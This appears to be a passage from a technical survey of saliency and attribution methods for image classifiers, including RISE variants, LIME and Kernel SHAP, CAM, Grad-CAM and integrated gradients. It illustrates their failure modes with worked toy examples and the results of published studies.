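Hatakeyama and colleagues built MC-RISE, a version of RISE that does test colour. It covers the hidden cells at random with red, green, blue, white or black, and makes a separate map for each colour. Each map shows how much the class score changes on average when that colour covers a pixel instead of leaving it visible. If all five colours have the same effect, the region's colour probably matters little and its texture or shape matters more. For the black sheep, the useful comparison would be between white and black covers, since both erase the texture of the fleece.

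They tried this on a "priority road" sign that a network had misread as "no vehicles". Covering the sign's centre with red strongly raised the score for the correct class, and they suggest that overexposure had washed out the colour. But the German sign has a yellow centre, and yellow wasn't among the five colours, so red may have been the closest available. On ordinary photographs, many of the maps hardly differed between colours.

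### Maps that do not settle

If RISE has used enough masks, a second run with new masks should give almost the same map. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, checked this with ResNet50 on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. For each photograph they made three maps, each from an independent set of 32,768 masks, about four times the recommended number. They counted the maps as converged if the distance between them (the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixels) was below 2,000. The maps converged for only 389 of the photographs.

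The exact count depends on that threshold, which they placed at the peak of the distribution of distances and then checked by eye. A distance of 2,000 is about 9 per pixel, but average probabilities can differ by at most 1, so they must have rescaled the maps first. If they stretched each map to its own range, they also magnified the noise in maps with little contrast. Some of the 611 failures may therefore be pictures in which no region stood out much.

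RISE failed on one photograph of several goldfish. Brunke and colleagues suggest that with half the picture visible, at least one goldfish is nearly always in view, so every mask gets a high score. This is the same problem as in the two-dog case, but with more animals. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.9 when any of six goldfish is visible and 0.1 otherwise. When p is 0.5, RISE scores a goldfish only 0.0125 higher than the background. The standard error with 4,000 masks is about 0.014, which is larger than the difference. When p is 0.1, the difference grows to about 0.43 and the standard error only to 0.03.

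The real goldfish maps did converge when Brunke and colleagues lowered p to 0.1, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. A low p isn't a general solution, though. Covering 90% of the picture takes the input even further from the training data. It also weakens the signal from parts that work only together, because few masks keep both. For the classifier g, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the difference between a and c from 0.2 to about 0.07.

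Grid size had no consistent effect on how closely separate runs agreed, either. Brunke and colleagues tried grids from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 on two photographs of dogs. Finer grids gave more distinct peaks on the individual dogs in both, but the maps from separate runs differed more in one photograph and less in the other. For the goldfish, several combinations of p and grid size converged to different maps. More masks can't remove these differences, because each map is a correct estimate of a different average.

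The fill value also affects the map. RISE normally applies its masks after the network's preprocessing has subtracted an average colour, so a hidden pixel takes on that colour. Brunke and colleagues replaced it with black, grey, white or a strong blur, using only pictures whose maps had converged. For one picture of a bird, the map highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another. They show four such pictures but don't measure how common the problem is.

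They conclude that perturbation methods are unreliable and should not be used in practice. Their evidence justifies a good deal of distrust in a single map made with the default settings. It is weaker against RISE in general, since anyone can run the tool twice with new masks to detect a map that hasn't converged, and can repeat the analysis with another fill.

Petsiuk and colleagues also ran RISE three times and found little variation in accuracy averaged over whole datasets, but this average can stay steady while individual maps change. RISE had the best average rank for stability in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), but those tests made small changes to the picture under a fixed random seed and did not compare different random sets of masks.

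### Fewer or better chosen masks

Petsiuk and colleagues left choosing masks more intelligently to future work. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) drew their masks from a sequence designed to cover the possibilities evenly, and let each cell be dimmed to any degree. They scored each cell by its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the class score that involves the cell, alone or in combination with others. With masks that either keep or remove each part, this index is two thirds for a and b in the toy classifier and zero for c.

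They compared how fast the two methods' rankings of image regions settle, using 500 ImageNet photographs and the network EfficientNet. For each method, they measured the correlation between its ranking after fewer runs of the network and its ranking after 10,000 runs. After 1,000 runs, the correlation was 0.65 for RISE and 0.80 for the other method. After 7,000 runs, it was 0.73 for RISE and 0.97 for the other method. The low correlation for RISE supports Brunke and colleagues' finding that its maps often haven't settled at the recommended number of masks.

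A Sobol index has no sign, so evidence for and against a class looks the same. The paper offers a signed version, which takes the sign from occluding each cell once. This fails for the two dogs, because occluding either one changes nothing and so provides no sign.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, reduced the computation further. They measure how strongly the class score depends statistically on whether a mask keeps a cell, using 764 or 1,536 masks on a 7 by 7 grid. With 764 masks, a map for ResNet50 took about 1 second, compared with 8.4 seconds for RISE. The maps did better than those of RISE on one common test of faithfulness and worse on another. The method can also score pairs of cells, which a map with one number per pixel cannot show. In a picture of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored higher than any single region.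 Novello and colleagues picked their examples by hand, however, and note that not all pictures have significant interactions.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) adapts RISE to explain why a network represents two inputs as similar or different. RISE weights every mask, but this method keeps only those with the largest effects in either direction and subtracts one group from the other. Using both groups doubled the number of useful masks and averaged out more of the noise.

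*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes Transformer Input Sampling, a method for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, or tokens. The method drops some of these tokens. Dropped tokens need no fill value, which avoids one of the problems that Brunke and colleagues found. But the method requires access to the tokens after the network has divided the image, so it can't be used on a commercial service that accepts only whole images.

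## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

Like RISE, LIME runs the classifier on many copies of an input with random parts removed. It then fits a simple model that predicts each copy's class score from the parts that remain. This model is usually a weighted sum with one weight per part, and the weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that diagnoses flu. In one patient's explanation, "sneeze" and "headache" have positive weights, so they count towards flu, while "no fatigue" counts against it.

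### The algorithm

LIME first divides the input x into d′ parts that a person can recognise, such as words or superpixels. A mask z′ is a list of d′ ones and zeros, with a one for each part it keeps. Filling in the removed parts turns z′ into an altered copy z that the classifier can score. The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate model g, out of a permitted set G, that minimises a sum of two terms:

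ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the class score, L measures how poorly g imitates f near x, πₓ sets how much each copy counts, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues make these choices:

g(z′) = w · z′

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The vector w holds the weights of the parts, and the software adds an intercept. D is the distance between the copy and the original, such as cosine distance for text or Euclidean distance for images. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. Ω is zero if at most K weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so the explanation shows the user at most K parts.

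Finding the best K parts exactly is intractable, so LIME approximates them with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to exactly zero. LIME loosens the penalty until K parts have gained nonzero weights. It then fits new weights for those K parts by weighted least squares, without the penalty.

The time LIME takes depends mostly on the classifier. In 2016, using 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain one prediction of a random forest took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one picture for the Inception network took about ten minutes. In one such picture, Inception mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME's explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard.

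Ribeiro and colleagues also describe SP-LIME, a method for choosing which explained examples to show a user who wants to judge the whole classifier. It scores each word's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the explained texts. It then repeatedly adds the text whose explanation covers the most importance not yet covered. This greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. SP-LIME works for text because the same words recur in different texts. Superpixels don't recur across photographs in this way, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave images to future work.

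### Text, images and tables

In a text, each part is a distinct word, so removing "good" removes every "good" in the review. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey of LIME and its variants, *Which LIME should I trust?*, that the software may delete the word or replace it with a placeholder.

For images, the default software differs from the algorithm in the 2016 paper. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the defaults. The quickshift algorithm divides the image into superpixels, or regions of similar colour, often about a hundred. LIME makes 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, it keeps each superpixel with probability one half and fills the removed ones with their own mean colour. The 2016 paper used grey, and chose at random both how many superpixels to keep and which ones. The software also uses cosine distance and replaces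 the Lasso with ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. The user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive weights.

There is no obvious way to remove a column from a table, since a person must have some age. LIME instead divides each column into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Explaining the Explainer*. For each new row, it picks a bin at random in every column and draws a value from that bin. The mask has a one where the new value falls in the same bin as the original and a zero elsewhere. The weight for "age" therefore reflects how predictions differ between people in the original person's age bracket and people in all the other brackets, older and younger together.

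### How "local" changes the answer

For the toy classifier f = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab), we can compute the surrogate exactly from all eight masks. If every mask counts equally, the weight for a is the mean score with a present minus the mean score with a removed, or 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The weight for b is also 0.4, the weight for c is 0, and the intercept is 0.3. Like RISE, LIME identifies the redundant pair. But for the intact input the surrogate predicts 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1, although the true score is 0.9 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

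A narrower kernel improves that prediction and changes the weights. If D² is the number of removed parts, each removal multiplies a copy's influence by exp(−1/σ²). *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that this is equivalent to counting all copies equally but keeping each part with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). The weights for a and b are then 0.8/(1 + exp(1/σ²)). The table also shows the second classifier, g = 0.1 + 0.8ab, whose score rises only when both parts are present. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces.

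| Kernel width σ | Weight of a and of b, either part is enough (f) | Surrogate's score for the intact input (true score 0.9) | R² for f | Weight of a and of b, both parts are needed (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 |

The top row matches debiased RISE, and the bottom row matches occlusion. LIME covers the range between them, and σ determines where an explanation falls. Both ends are correct, but they measure different things. With both dogs in view, removing one changes nothing, so 0 is right for small changes to this photograph, but each dog matters across all combinations of dogs present or absent. A user who sees only a heat map can't tell which of these effects it shows.

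The cosine weights in the image software fall in between. On the toy classifier with σ = 0.25, they give about 0.18 for a and b, and −0.006 for c. The classifier ignores c, but LIME gives very little influence to copies with nearly everything removed. Among the other copies, those without a and b usually still have c, so in the surrogate, c slightly lowers the score.

The limit K can hide the redundancy again. With K = 1, the Lasso keeps only one of two equally good parts, and which one it keeps depends on the random draw of masks. The explanation then shows one dog with a weight of about 0.4 and leaves out the other.

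### What LIME assumes

LIME works best when the class score is close to a weighted sum of the parts. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. This is sensible, but in the table R² falls to zero just as the surrogate's score for the intact input becomes exact. With a narrow kernel, a low R² can mean that removing a single part barely changes the class score.

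The parts also have to suit the classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans p superpixels, LIME gives each one a weight of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. When the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1, but when it spans five, each gets about 0.06. So the weights for the same detector depend heavily on where quickshift draws the superpixel borders.

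Sometimes no superpixel corresponds to the property a classifier uses, as with the classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". Suppose its score depends only on how much of the picture is sepia. Filling a superpixel with its mean colour leaves it sepia, so the score stays the same and every weight is zero. Filling it with grey makes the picture a little less sepia, so the weights spread over the whole photograph according to area. Someone who had not already thought of the sepia tone would not discover it from either map. LIME accepts other kinds of parts, so one could define "sepia tone" as a single part, but only after guessing that the tone matters. A probe requires the same guess and can test it with one edited copy of the photograph.

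Occlusion can miss an important region that looks like its fill, and Garreau and Mardaoui point out the same risk for LIME. LIME's default fill, the average colour of each superpixel, increases this risk because a superpixel of nearly uniform colour hardly changes when it is filled. If LIME filled the fleece of the black sheep, it would leave a flat black patch. A classifier that labelled the animal a cow because of its colour would still have that colour in its input.

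### What the weights converge to

Random sampling adds noise to the weights, but with enough copies they settle. Garreau and Mardaoui prove this for images and give an explicit formula for the limit. With a very wide kernel it reduces to

βⱼ = 2 (E[f | part j kept] − E[f]),

which is the debiased RISE score for masks that keep half the parts. If a classifier is the sum of two simpler ones, its explanation is the sum of theirs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves the same property for text and finds that the weights make sense for linear models and simple decision trees.

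The proof for images is little help in choosing the number of copies. The number it shows to be sufficient grows with the seventh power of the number of parts and with exp(4/σ²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width of σ = 0.25. Far fewer copies may be enough in practice, but you can only find out by repeating the run.

On tabular data, LIME's results are mixed. Garreau and von Luxburg tested it on the linear model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which uses only the first two of ten columns. LIME correctly gave the other eight a weight of zero, but it gave the first two weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends on them equally strongly. When the kernel width changed from 1 to 0.53, the second column's weight fell to zero.

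This happens because a column's weight depends on the difference between the average score inside the original value's bin and the average outside it. If that bin is in the middle, higher values outside it raise the outside average and lower ones reduce it. At one particular width these effects cancel exactly, and a column that matters looks irrelevant. Garreau and von Luxburg measured distance between the actual values, but the software by default compares only the bins, so the critical width of 0.53 may not apply to it. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default software. It confirms that LIME ignores columns a linear model doesn't use, but finds that LIME produces artefacts that may mislead when a model divides the data into regions, as decision trees do.

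### Kernel SHAP and Shapley values

Instead of choosing a kernel by trial, one can first decide which properties the attributions should have and derive the kernel from them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, do this with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. To compute it, one starts with everything removed, adds the parts one at a time in some order, and records how much the score rises with each. A part's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. With M parts this equals

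φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of parts that doesn't contain i, and f(S) is the score when only the parts in S are present.

In the toy classifier, *a* comes before *b* in three of the six orders and raises the score by 0.8. In the other three, *b* is already there and *a* adds nothing. The average for *a* is 0.4, and by the same reasoning *b* gets 0.4 and *c* gets 0.

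Lundberg and Lee prove that among all attributions that add up parts in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The attributions plus the score of the empty input equal the actual score. A part that is missing from the input gets zero. If a classifier changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the part's attribution doesn't fall. LIME with equal weights lacks the first property on the toy classifier, because its total is 1.1 rather than 0.9.

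They also show that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and gives a mask that keeps k of the M parts the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from M. This is *Kernel SHAP*. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty mask, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both. In the toy example the intercept becomes 0.1, and 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 is the correct score of 0.9.

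With 15 parts, these weights make a mask that keeps only one part count about 1,700 times as much as one that keeps seven, and exactly as much as one that removes only one part, so they don't measure closeness to the input. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared this kernel with LIME's and found that the choice of kernel significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among the parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes Kernel SHAP as a special case of LIME and concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions.

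The three properties don't always make Shapley values more informative. The classifiers f and g have the same Shapley values, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and the same intercept, 0.1, so Kernel SHAP, like debiased RISE, doesn't distinguish them. LIME with equal weights does give them different intercepts, 0.3 and −0.1, though users rarely look at intercepts.

Kernel SHAP also has to estimate its values when there are many parts. *shapr* (2025), which documents a software package, describes the usual shortcuts. The program always includes the full and empty masks, replacing their infinite weights with a large constant such as a million, and samples the others in proportion to their weights. Kernel SHAP still needs a rule for filling in the missing parts, so the difficulties with fill values remain.

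### Unstable explanations

If two inputs are nearly the same and the classifier treats them alike, one would expect similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested this by searching close to each input for the point whose explanation differed most, relative to the size of the change:

L̂(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖,

where E(x) is the list of attributions for x, and x̃ ranges over the inputs close to x. On a small artificial dataset, the explanations from LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a neural network. On images of handwritten digits, small changes affected all the tested methods, and LIME most of all. Adding slight noise to a digit barely altered the network's probability but sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically.

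The search allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search is less likely to find the worst case, so the comparison probably understates the instability of these two methods. But LIME's explanation can also change between runs on the same input, and the measure doesn't separate this sampling noise from real sensitivity to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also question whether an explanation should be stable when the classifier is not. Someone debugging a classifier may want to see its erratic behaviour.

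Tan and colleagues measured the sampling noise by explaining 100 ImageNet photographs ten times each with different random seeds and comparing the 20 highest-weighted superpixels. With σ = 0.25 and more than 2,000 copies, two runs shared roughly 11 of their top 20, an overlap of about 0.4 when the number of shared superpixels is divided by the number that appeared in either list.

They trace this to the kernel. A copy of a picture with 20 superpixels typically loses about ten of them, and at this width its weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy that loses only one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. The copies then have almost no effect on the regression, and the penalty on large weights shrinks the fitted weights towards zero. In the classifier g, parts a and b should each get a weight of 0.8 with a narrow kernel, but with 1,000 copies and the standard penalty they get about 0.00001.

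This explanation assumes that distance grows with the number of removed parts. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui report as the default for images, a copy missing half its superpixels has a weight of about 0.5, however many superpixels there are. They therefore treat the penalty as negligible, while Tan and colleagues find that it dominates. The 11-in-20 figure is good evidence against narrow kernels, but the default image software may be more stable than this figure suggests.

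### Repairs and variants

By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper. Knab and colleagues catalogue nearly 50 variants and sort the problems these variants address into five types, which often overlap.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example of a variant |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | The altered copies don't represent the classifier's behaviour near the input | LSLIME samples around the nearest point where the label changes |
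| Fidelity | The surrogate imitates the classifier poorly | LIMEtree replaces the weighted sum with regression trees |
| Interpretability | Users can't make sense of the parts or the display | audioLIME splits music into vocals and instruments that users can listen to |
| Stability | Explanations change between runs or after tiny changes to the input | DLIME replaces random copies with similar examples from the training data |
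| Efficiency | Too many runs of the classifier | AttentionLIME uses a text model's attention weights to narrow the search |

One version of Tan and colleagues' GLIME changes only LIME's sampling. It removes fewer parts from each copy, with the probability given above, and counts every copy equally, whereas LIME removes half the parts and then discounts most of the copies. With enough copies it converges to the same explanation as LIME, and in their tests 200 to 400 copies were enough for a stable result. This seems a clear improvement for anyone who wants a narrow kernel.

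A second version adds random noise to the picture instead of removing parts. This needs no fill value and keeps the picture closer to the original, and the surrogates had a higher R² than LIME's. But like EVA, it measures the effect of small changes rather than the effect of removing an object.

*Anchors*, by the same team as LIME, uses a short rule instead of weights. It searches for a rule, such as "the review contains 'not bad'", under which the label stays the same with high probability while the rest of the input varies. In the toy classifier, the rules "a is present" and "b is present" correspond to the two minimal abductive explanations, but Anchors checks its rules on random samples, so it can only estimate how likely the label is to stay the same, not prove that it always will.

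Other variants replace the weighted sum with a more flexible surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, first fit an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies. They then turn the tree into a small neural network, making its yes-or-no splits gradual, and adjust the network to match the classifier more closely. They tested this method, NDT-LIME, on eight neural networks, each trained on a different table of data.

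The new method's R² was higher than a linear surrogate's on seven of the eight tables. On California Housing it rose from 0.297 to 0.960, but an ordinary decision tree already reached 0.890, so most of the gain came from using a tree. On the eighth table, Ames Housing, the new method scored 0.713 against the linear surrogate's 0.865. Its explanations were also less stable across repeated runs on all eight tables. Most of the differences were small, but on a table of handwritten digits the average similarity between runs fell from 0.980 to 0.816.

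The toy classifier suggests why a better fit can make explanations less stable. A tree can reproduce f perfectly by testing whether a is present and, if it is not, whether b is. It can do so equally well by testing b first. Small random differences in sampling may determine which tree results, though the two seem to explain the prediction differently. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that some variation between runs raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only a user who runs the method several times and has some way to recognise the best result.

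It is hard to say which variant is best overall. Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half the methods, and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compare theirs with several others and have published their code, but they tested it only on tabular data.

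## Class activation maps and gradient saliency

Occlusion, RISE and LIME run a classifier hundreds or thousands of times to make one map. With access to the network's internals, a single run can be enough. A class activation map uses the values in the network's last convolutional layer, which still indicate roughly where in the picture each visual pattern occurred. Gradient saliency calculates how strongly the class score responds to a small change in each pixel.

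### Splitting the class score by position

A convolutional layer has many *channels*, each of which responds to one kind of visual pattern. Let fₖ(x, y) be the response of channel k at cell (x, y) of a coarse grid laid over the picture. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues built, global average pooling turns each channel into a single number, and one linear layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up. If wₖᶜ is the weight of channel k for class c, the logit is

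Sᶜ = Σₖ [ wₖᶜ · Σ fₖ(x, y) ],

where the inner sum runs over all cells. (An average is this sum divided by the number of cells, a constant that the weights can absorb.) Adding up the channels first and the cells second gives the same total:

Sᶜ = Σ Mᶜ(x, y), with Mᶜ(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y).

Mᶜ is the *class activation map*, or CAM. Its values add up to the logit if the linear layer adds no constant. Zhou and colleagues set that constant to zero and found this made little or no difference to accuracy.

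The table works through a grid of two by two cells with two channels, whose weights for the class are 0.5 and −1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Response of channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| CAM | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The logit is 0, as it would be if neither channel responded, but the map shows that this picture contains equally strong evidence for and against the class.

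A CAM can also mark both dogs in our toy photograph. Suppose each dog adds 4.4 to the logit for "dog" and the only rival class has a logit of 2.2. The probability of "dog" is then 0.1 with no dog in view, 0.9 with one and 0.999 with two, almost the same as in the toy classifier. Covering either dog lowers the probability by only 0.1, but the CAM gives each dog 4.4. This advantage comes more from using the logit than from the CAM, since an occlusion map of the logit would also give each dog 4.4. Neither map shows that one dog would have been enough for the classifier to predict "dog".

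A region can also lower a class's probability by supporting another class, which the first class's map doesn't show. Subtracting the other class's map shows this, because the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. ResNet50 already ends in pooling and a single linear layer, so for the photograph of the black sheep one could subtract the map for "sheep" from the map for "cow". Apart from a constant, the result would show exactly how much each region contributed to the logit for "cow" being higher than the logit for "sheep".

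The sum is exact for grid cells but not for pixels. Drawing a heat map involves enlarging the grid to the size of the picture, as though each cell responded only to the pixels directly beneath it, but in a deep network each cell responds to a much wider area.

Zhou and colleagues replaced layers and retrained to get suitable networks, which reduced accuracy somewhat. The share of pictures with a wrong top label rose from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's figure to 44.9%.

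"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" tests the maps by localisation. It draws a box around the largest connected region of cells above 20% of the map's maximum, and counts an error if none of the network's five best guesses has both the right label and a good enough box. GoogLeNet's error was 42.9%, or 37.1% with a hand-tuned rule for choosing boxes. AlexNet, trained on boxes that people had drawn, had an error of 34.2%, but the fairer comparison is with GoogLeNet trained on such boxes, which reached 26.7%. The maps' result is still striking for a network that had never been given a box in training, though good localisation doesn't make a map faithful. The maps do at least depend on the class. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

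### Grad-CAM: averaged slopes instead of weights

Most networks with several layers after the last convolution have no single weight that links a channel to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with a slope. They compute how fast the logit changes with the channel's response at each cell, and average over the Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂Sᶜ/∂fₖ(x, y).

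The map is then

L(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x, y)).

Grad-CAM needs one run of the network and part of a backward pass, with no retraining. In a network that suits CAM, the slope is the same at every cell of a channel and proportional to the weight wₖᶜ, so Grad-CAM reproduces the CAM, apart from a constant factor and the negative values, which it sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and report that localisation was worse when they were kept. Without them, though, the map no longer adds up to the logit. In the two-by-two example, the map would show 2 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, although the picture's logit is 0.

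In other networks the averaging also loses information about position. Suppose a channel responds with 4 in the top left cell and 2 in the bottom right, and the next layer multiplies the top left response by 1 and ignores the rest. The logit is 4. The four slopes are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives 1 to the top left cell and 0.5 to the bottom right. The bottom right cell gets half the score of the top left cell, although it has no effect on the logit. If the layer also multiplied the bottom right response by −1, the average slope would be 0 and the map would be blank, although the logit would be 2.

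Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on an unaltered VGG-16 network with CAM on the version that Zhou and colleagues had retrained. When only the top label counted, the localisation error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 57.2% for CAM. This error includes wrong labels as well as misplaced boxes, and the retrained network mislabelled more pictures. By these figures, among correctly labelled pictures, CAM's box was right about 64% of the time and Grad-CAM's about 62%. Grad-CAM's maps are therefore no better than CAM's by this measure, and its advantage is that it explains the network people actually use.

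Grad-CAM has many variants, which *Position* (2026) stresses aren't interchangeable. For example, Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to handle several objects of the same class, and LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for each position. These methods were all designed for convolutional networks, and Grad-CAM fails on some transformers.

### Scores where the network could not look

The false score in the bottom right cell also appears in a realistic network. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau modified VGG16 so that it could not use the bottom of the picture. They permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lower 9 of the 14 rows of cells to the layers above. The remaining five rows don't respond to the bottom 54 rows of pixels (24% of the picture), so nothing there can affect any class score. The network still put the right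 label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this change.

They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind at the bottom. They made one set by joining strips from two photographs, and the other by having an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another. Each map's score is the square root of the sum of its squared values in the unusable strip, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. A faithful map should score 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score about 49.

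| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that seven of the eight methods they tested gave positive scores to the strip. They attribute this to using one coefficient for a whole channel, as in the worked example above. They also prove that, for a simpler network with random weights and more than 20 channels, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the picture isn't black, even in the half that the network ignores.

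HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying each response by its own slope, which would give the correct 4, 0, 0 and 0 in the worked example. But it left 61% of the picture blank, although the network could use all but 24%. Enlarging the grid causes this mismatch. The five connected rows of cells cover roughly the top third of the enlarged map but respond to pixels in the top three quarters of the picture. An ordinary CAM has the same problem, so the edge of a highlighted region doesn't reliably show where the evidence ends.

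Few real networks have a block this sharp, and the study doesn't show how large the false scores are in ordinary use. Probing would expose the error, because replacing the lower animal with grass or covering it with a grey square would leave every class score unchanged.

### The slope at each pixel

For a class score S and a picture x, the plain gradient method gives pixel i the attribution ∂S/∂xᵢ. This slope is the rate at which the score changes when only that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass computes the slopes for all the pixels. For the linear model S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slopes are w₁ and w₂, which fully describe the model. For a neural network, the slopes at x describe the model only very close to x.

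To apply this to the toy classifier, we have to let a, b and c take values between 0 and 1, as though the parts could fade. From f = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab), the slopes are

∂f/∂a = 0.8(1 − b), ∂f/∂b = 0.8(1 − a), ∂f/∂c = 0.

All three are 0 at the intact input, so the gradient map is blank, like the occlusion map. This is *saturation*, where the evidence has already raised the score to a level that slight changes no longer affect. Saturation can also occur with a single part. If a score rises with the amount of fleece in view until half the sheep is visible and then stays level, the slope is zero for a picture of a whole sheep. Occlusion would reveal that part, because covering the whole sheep lowers the score.

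Gradient maps of real photographs also tend to be speckled, with large differences between neighbouring pixels. *SmoothGrad* reduces this by adding random noise gᵢ to the picture N times and averaging the resulting maps:

E_smooth(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ).

It doesn't cure saturation in the toy classifier. Noise moves b above 1 as often as below it, so the slope 0.8(1 − b) averages out at zero. (It would not if one averaged the absolute values of the slopes.)

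### Integrated gradients and the baseline

*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation by averaging the slopes along a path that starts before the plateau. The user chooses a *baseline* x′, often a black picture, to stand for the absence of evidence. The method then blends the baseline into the real picture in equal steps, averages each pixel's slope over the steps, and multiplies the average by how far the pixel moved:

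IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

For the toy classifier with the baseline (0, 0, 0), all three parts equal t along the path. The slope for a is 0.8(1 − t), which averages 0.4, and a changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.4. The attribution for b is also 0.4, and the attribution for c is 0. These are also the Shapley values from the section on LIME. They add up to 0.8, the score of the intact input minus the score of the baseline. *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) gives this equality as a general property of the method.

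The table compares the attributions of a and b for the toy classifier f and for g = 0.1 + 0.8ab, in which both parts are necessary. The attribution of c is 0 in every row.

| Method | a and b, either part is enough (f) | a and b, both parts are needed (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient at the intact input | 0 | 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, all parts absent in the baseline | 0.4 | 0.4 |
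| Integrated gradients, all parts half faded in the baseline | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Like debiased RISE and Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients can't distinguish the two pairs when all parts are absent in the baseline. The last row shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline. With a half-faded baseline, most of the rise in f happens before the path begins, so little is left to divide among the parts. If the baseline contains dog a, which is enough for the class, every attribution is 0.

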